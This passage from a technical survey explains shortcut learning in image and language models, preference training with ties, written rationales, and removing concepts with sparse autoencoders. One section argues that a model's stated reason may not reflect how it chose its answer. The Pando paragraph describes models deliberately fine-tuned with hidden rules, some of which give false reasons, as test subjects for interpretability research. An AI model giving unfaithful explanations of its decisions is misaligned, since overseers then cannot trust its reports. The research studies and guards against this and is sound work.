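| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| ConvNeXt, Spawrious | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

The first two rows show that discarding an informative context can hurt performance. Many mushrooms grow only in certain surroundings or near related specimens, so the background is evidence about the species. BioCLIP, a model for biological images, dropped even more on the mushrooms without the background, from 18.6% to 13.6%. However, some of these losses come from badly placed boxes, and some of the gain from combining predictions probably comes from averaging out errors, as happens whenever two predictions complement each other.

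On Spawrious, the combined method scores 11 points lower than using the object alone. It picks the more confident answer, and a classifier that has learned a shortcut can be very confident. If the whole-picture classifier gives a cow on sand 95% for "camel" and the cropped cow gets 90% for "cow", the method answers "camel". Using the context safely would require knowing when it no longer predicts the label, and the classifier's confidence doesn't show that.

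## Do the problem and the remedy carry over to language models?

Language models can learn the wrong feature in the same way as image classifiers. In one controlled experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by training it further on new data to tell Spanish code from English prose. "Spanish or English" and "code or prose" fitted the labels equally well, just as animal and background do when every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. When the researchers tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

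### Which of two features a model learns

The researchers ran the same contest between 37 features, such as whether a passage was confident or hedged, medical or not, and accurate or false. They could build 663 pairs of features and trained on each pair in both directions, for a total of 1,326 contests. A larger language model wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both categories. The researchers labeled the categories only "X" and "Y" in the prompt, so the prompt gave no hint about which feature mattered.

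To measure the outcome for language against code, let $p_1$ be the probability that the model puts Spanish prose in the category of the Spanish training passages, and $p_2$ the probability that it puts English code in the category of the English ones. The score is

$$D=\tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}+\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}\right]$$

It is positive if the model follows the language and negative if it follows the code. Probabilities of 95% and 88%, for example, give $D = 2.47$. The researchers found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength $s$, so that

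$$D\approx s_{\text{language}}-s_{\text{code}}$$

The feature strengths work much like chess ratings. When the researchers left out one pair of features and calculated the strengths from all the other pairs, the stronger feature won the missing contest 92.4% of the time.

Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmful advice, flattery of the user and references to being an AI were among the weakest. The order was largely the same in a model with 27 billion parameters, although harmfulness was stronger there. A lie detector trained on examples in which the lies also differ in style may therefore learn to detect style instead.

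An instruction that named the intended feature usually made the fine-tuned model rely more on that feature, even when the model had been favouring another one. The instruction can partly substitute for a mask because it specifies the task where the labels don't. The instruction had little effect on probes trained on the model's activations.

Giving each feature a single fixed strength can't explain every result. The model learned mood when the happy passages were confident and the sad ones hedged, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. The researchers left most of the programming to AI systems without a detailed code review. They thought it likely that at least one of their conclusions was wrong, but gave their overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

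### Half of the question is often enough

Shortcuts also occur in standard text datasets, where nobody planted them. In natural language inference, the task from the UNMASK tests, a model judges whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) trained a small network on a standard collection of about 550,000 such pairs, and it reached 89.4% accuracy. The same kind of network, trained on the hypothesis alone, still reached 61.6%, although guessing would give 33.3% and the relation can't be judged without the premise.

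The clues come from the way people wrote the sentences. An easy way to contradict "a boy in a large pool" is to write "nobody is in a pool". All 1,784 hypotheses in the training data that contain "nobody is" are labeled "contradiction". Vague words such as "an animal" tend to mark hypotheses that follow from the premise, and guesses about a person's intentions tend to mark the third category.

To test whether a classifier that sees both sentences relies on these clues, Román Jaimes had a language model rewrite the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The ordinary network got both versions right in 63.5% of cases. After further training on rewritten pairs, mixed with a fresh sample of the original data on every pass, it got both right in 81.0% of cases, and its ordinary accuracy fell by only one point. The same rewriting procedure produced the training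 and test pairs, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of shortcuts.

### Preference training and unlimited data

Developers use several methods to turn a general language model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate good responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good-or-bad label for each response.

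In 2025, researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and KTO on artificial tasks in mathematics, instruction-following and answering questions from documents, with misleading artefacts in 10% or 90% of the training data. The higher share often, but not always, reduced performance. No method was the most robust on every task. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on tasks with a lot of context to read.

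Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, argue that DPO can go on relying on spurious features however much data it gets. They describe each response by a list of features. Some are signal, which makes the response good, and others are context, such as length or agreement with the user. Let $\Delta$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and $w$ the change in the model's weights since the start of training. The loss for one pair is

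$$-\ln\sigma(\beta\,w\cdot\Delta),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

where $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the model to its starting point. If the scores $\beta\,w\cdot\Delta$ stay small, the weights settle where

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^{\top}]\,w=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta]$$

A model can come to give weight to context in two ways. If preferred responses are longer on average, the first training step already raises the weight on length. If length correlates with quality, some of the weight that belongs to quality goes to length instead, even when preferred and rejected responses are equally long on average.

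Suppose the two responses in a pair always differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length. The better response is longer in 75% of pairs, and people prefer the better response in 60% of pairs. The table gives the solutions to the equation for three cases, with weights in units of $2/\beta$.

| Preferred response is the longer one in | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of pairs | 0.27 | −0.13 |
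| 55% of pairs | 0.20 | 0 |
| 60% of pairs | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The equation contains only averages over the whole distribution of pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't change its solution. Moya and colleagues prove that whenever either mechanism is present, the context weight is nonzero in all but special cases.

The middle row is one of those special cases. It describes people who choose by quality alone and pick the better response 60% of the time, so they pick the longer one in 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% of pairs. More generally, if choices depend only on quality and follow the probabilities that DPO's formula assumes, the weight on length goes to zero with unlimited data.

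The theorem therefore matters for data that depart from this ideal, as real data probably do. For example, annotators may favour long responses, as in the last row. The paper names such annotators as a source of the problem, although it formally assumes that changing only the context would not change people's preferences.

Length can also keep some weight when nobody prefers longer responses. If half the pairs differ by three units of quality, but people choose the better response only 60% of the time however large the difference, the weight on length is a third of the weight on quality.

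The exact results hold only for models that score responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, and only while the scores stay small. Moya and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends further by training a neural network on inputs that scrambled signal and context together. The network's accuracy on a test with reversed correlations stayed at about 25% as they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

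Developers often produce preference data by pairing a stronger model's responses with a weaker model's. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) argues that spurious features are more likely when the data come from only a few such pairs of models. If one model wrote every preferred response, any distinctive feature of its writing is enough to identify them.

### Training on ties

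The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to add ties, pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in context. The developer picks the "winner" of each tie at random and leaves the loss unchanged. If $m$ is the model's score for one response over the other, the average loss on a tie is

$$-\tfrac12\big[\ln\sigma(m)+\ln\sigma(-m)\big]$$

This loss is 0.69 at $m=0$ and 1.13 at $m=2$, so training pushes $m$ towards zero. The signal is the same in both responses, so only weight on the context can make $m$ differ from zero. A tie is roughly the text equivalent of pasting one cow onto two backgrounds.

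In the last row of the table above, suppose that half the training data are now ties whose responses differ by one unit in length. The weight on quality rises from 0.13 to 0.17, and the weight on length falls from 0.13 to 0.06. When the context differences are spread evenly over all context features, the share of the context weight that survives is at most

$$\frac{\alpha v}{\alpha v+(1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{tie}}}$$

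Here $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs, and $v$ and $v_{\text{tie}}$ are the average squared context differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. Ties with larger context differences therefore help more. The proof also requires a stability condition on how signal and context interact.

In one test, the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better. Building age, lobby size and the number of employees didn't matter, but in the training data they almost always favoured the better hotel.

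| Training | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Ties with less contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy on the reversed test to only 77%. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so extra data alone can't explain the larger gain from the other kind.

A follow-up asks which ties are worth using. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, first train a model without ties and then choose the ties on which it has the strongest preference. If the model is already indifferent, the tie teaches it nothing. For ties whose context differences follow the same pattern as the ordinary data, they prove that the expected reduction in reliance is proportional to

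$$m\,\tanh(m/2)$$

which grows with the size of $m$. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on a reversed hotel test was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. In a second task, the model had to prefer safe responses that usually contained more emojis in training and fewer in the test. There, selection raised accuracy from 59.3% to 68.4%. Both tasks let the researchers change the context without affecting quality. They leave open how to build reliable ties from natural text and how many to use.

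Critics have objected that this only weakens the correlation in the data, which anyone would do if they could. The reply is that ties are unusually easy to get, because annotators can declare two responses equally good. The researchers' impression is that some companies already collect such judgements and then throw them away. Nobody has to name the context either, as long as some of the tied pairs differ in it. This is an advantage over masks, because a person can't outline flattery, a confident tone or the brightness of an X-ray.

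A harder objection is that people may misjudge which responses are equal. Suppose they label responses by a quick impression that has a correlation of 0.8 with real quality, while a careful check would have a correlation of 0.95. Pairs that tie on the careful check can reduce the model's reliance on the quick impression, but a defender of the method conceded that they can't teach it to value anything the careful check misses. Biased judgements can even do harm. If annotators rate a long, slightly worse response equal to a short, better one, the tie trains the model to trade quality for length in the same way.

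Other remedies use different information. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the style that the ordinary pairs favour, with a weight that makes the average style difference zero at the start of training. This removes the direct push towards the style but not the indirect effect of its correlation with factual accuracy. In the first row of the earlier table, for example, length gets a negative weight even though preferred responses are, on average, no longer than rejected ones. The method relies on limited training to keep this indirect effect small. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning* instead trains reward models, which score responses for a later stage of training, so that their scores vary less with features such as length and tone.

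### Training on written reasons

Language models can also learn from reasons people write in ordinary sentences, which can express far more than a mask of zeros and ones. Alexis Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested whether such reasons lead a model to use the signal. (Alexis Ross is not the Ross who proposed the gradient penalty.) They trained six models, with 140 to 774 million parameters, to give an answer followed by a reason, and for comparison trained the same models to give only the answer. The tasks were natural language inference and multiple-choice questions that need common sense.

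The researchers then tested the models on hard questions, where words that usually went with one answer in training appeared with a different one. On the inference task, training with reasons made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when data were scarce. With more data, up to 100,000 examples, it lowered scores on hard questions for all of these models except the larger BART. Results for the T5 models were mixed. On the common-sense task, the gains with little data were mostly no larger than the uncertainty, and reasons tended to hurt the smaller models with all 7,598 examples. Within each family, the larger model generally benefited more. All six models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't show what reasons would do for a large model today.

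To test whether the content of the reasons mattered, the researchers shuffled them so that each example was paired with a reason from a different example. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, on the larger BART model with 1,000 inference examples.

| Test | Answers only | Correct reasons | Shuffled reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Questions edited to change the answer | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
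| Hard questions | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The benefit therefore depended on the content of the reasons, whereas Shrestha and colleagues had reproduced the gains from image markings by using random regions. The type of reason also mattered. With 1,000 common-sense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points.

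### Why a written reason may not be the real one

Alexis Ross and colleagues put the reason after the answer because earlier work had found that this order gave better results in fine-tuning. The model's probability for the whole output is then

$$P(\text{answer},\text{reason}\mid x)=P(\text{answer}\mid x)\;P(\text{reason}\mid\text{answer},x)$$

The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these two factors. A model can lower the second term by learning what people usually write about a contradiction, while still recognising contradictions by the word "nobody". The two terms share parameters, so learning to write reasons may change how the model chooses answers, but the loss does not require the answer to depend on the reason. Like an attribution map, the written reason can therefore be plausible without reflecting how the model chose its answer.

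*Pando* (2026) creates such models on purpose, to test methods of looking inside them. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules based on up to ten facts about each case. Some models learned to add a short reason that matched the rule, such as "because oversight = Low and risk > 70", and others learned to add one that did not. The researchers kept only models that made more than 95% of their decisions correctly, so even those that gave false reasons were nearly always right.

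### Removing a concept inside the network

If a model's explanation of itself is unreliable, a developer can look for the context in its internal activations and remove it there. Masking words in the text is often not enough, because a biography can reveal a person's gender through many words that also carry other information. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) propose a method called SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming) in *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

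It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations $a$ at some point in the model as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$a=\sum_i f_i\,v_i+b+\varepsilon$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction, $f_i$ is how strongly it is present, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. People can often interpret these directions, whereas single units of a network usually respond to several unrelated things. The procedure then has four steps:

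1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on its training data would change if each $f_i$ were zero.
2. Have a person inspect the influential features, using passages that activate them strongly, and judge which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant ones to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same data.

The simplest estimate in step 1 is $-f_i\,\partial m/\partial f_i$, where $m$ is the measure of performance. This is a slope multiplied by a value, like the contribution of greenness in the toy cow classifier. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points between zero and the actual value.

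The researchers tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so reweighting the examples could not separate profession from gender. The classifier used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features that explained its answers to be irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table gives results on a balanced test, where the answers of a classifier that ignores gender would match gender 50% of the time.

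| Classifier | Correct profession | Answer agrees with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Removal of 55 single units, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ordinary training on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with further training performed almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a male nurse or a female professor. As with a mask, the missing information came from a person's judgement about what the task is. This person didn't have to suspect gender in advance, because it showed up in the list of influential features. The fourth row shows that the dictionary helped, since removing the same number of single units worked much less well, even though the researchers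 chose those units using data that SHIFT didn't use.

The case was favourable because gender is easy to recognise and the model is tiny. The dictionaries also missed 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and inspection would miss any context in that remainder. Each model also needs its own dictionaries, and training them for a large model takes a lot of compute.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the method by finding the influential features with a sparse linear classifier. On the same biographies, its accuracy was similar to or slightly better than SHIFT's, with fewer features and much less computing time. Removing a spurious correlation has also become a routine test of the dictionaries, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes. A dictionary scores well if deleting a few of its features stops a probe from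 using gender, for example, to predict profession.

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned the shortcut. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes the unwanted concept during fine-tuning instead. If the unit vector $h$ is the concept's direction, the simplest way to delete it is to replace the activations $a$ with

$$a-(a\cdot h)\,h$$

The model then can't lower its loss by using that direction, so training on the examples keeps pushing it to learn something else. This counteracts the way an easy context slows learning of the signal. As with the concept-direction penalties for image models, removing a direction that mixes context and signal would remove some of both.

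Deleting a concept from a model's activations also prevents its legitimate use. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore changes the updates to the model's weights instead. This is meant to stop fine-tuning from linking the concept to the label while keeping the useful information the model had already learned to draw from it. The method finds the concept's direction from the weight changes that fine-tuning produces, without labelled examples of the concept. But context and signal can't be distinguished from weight changes alone.
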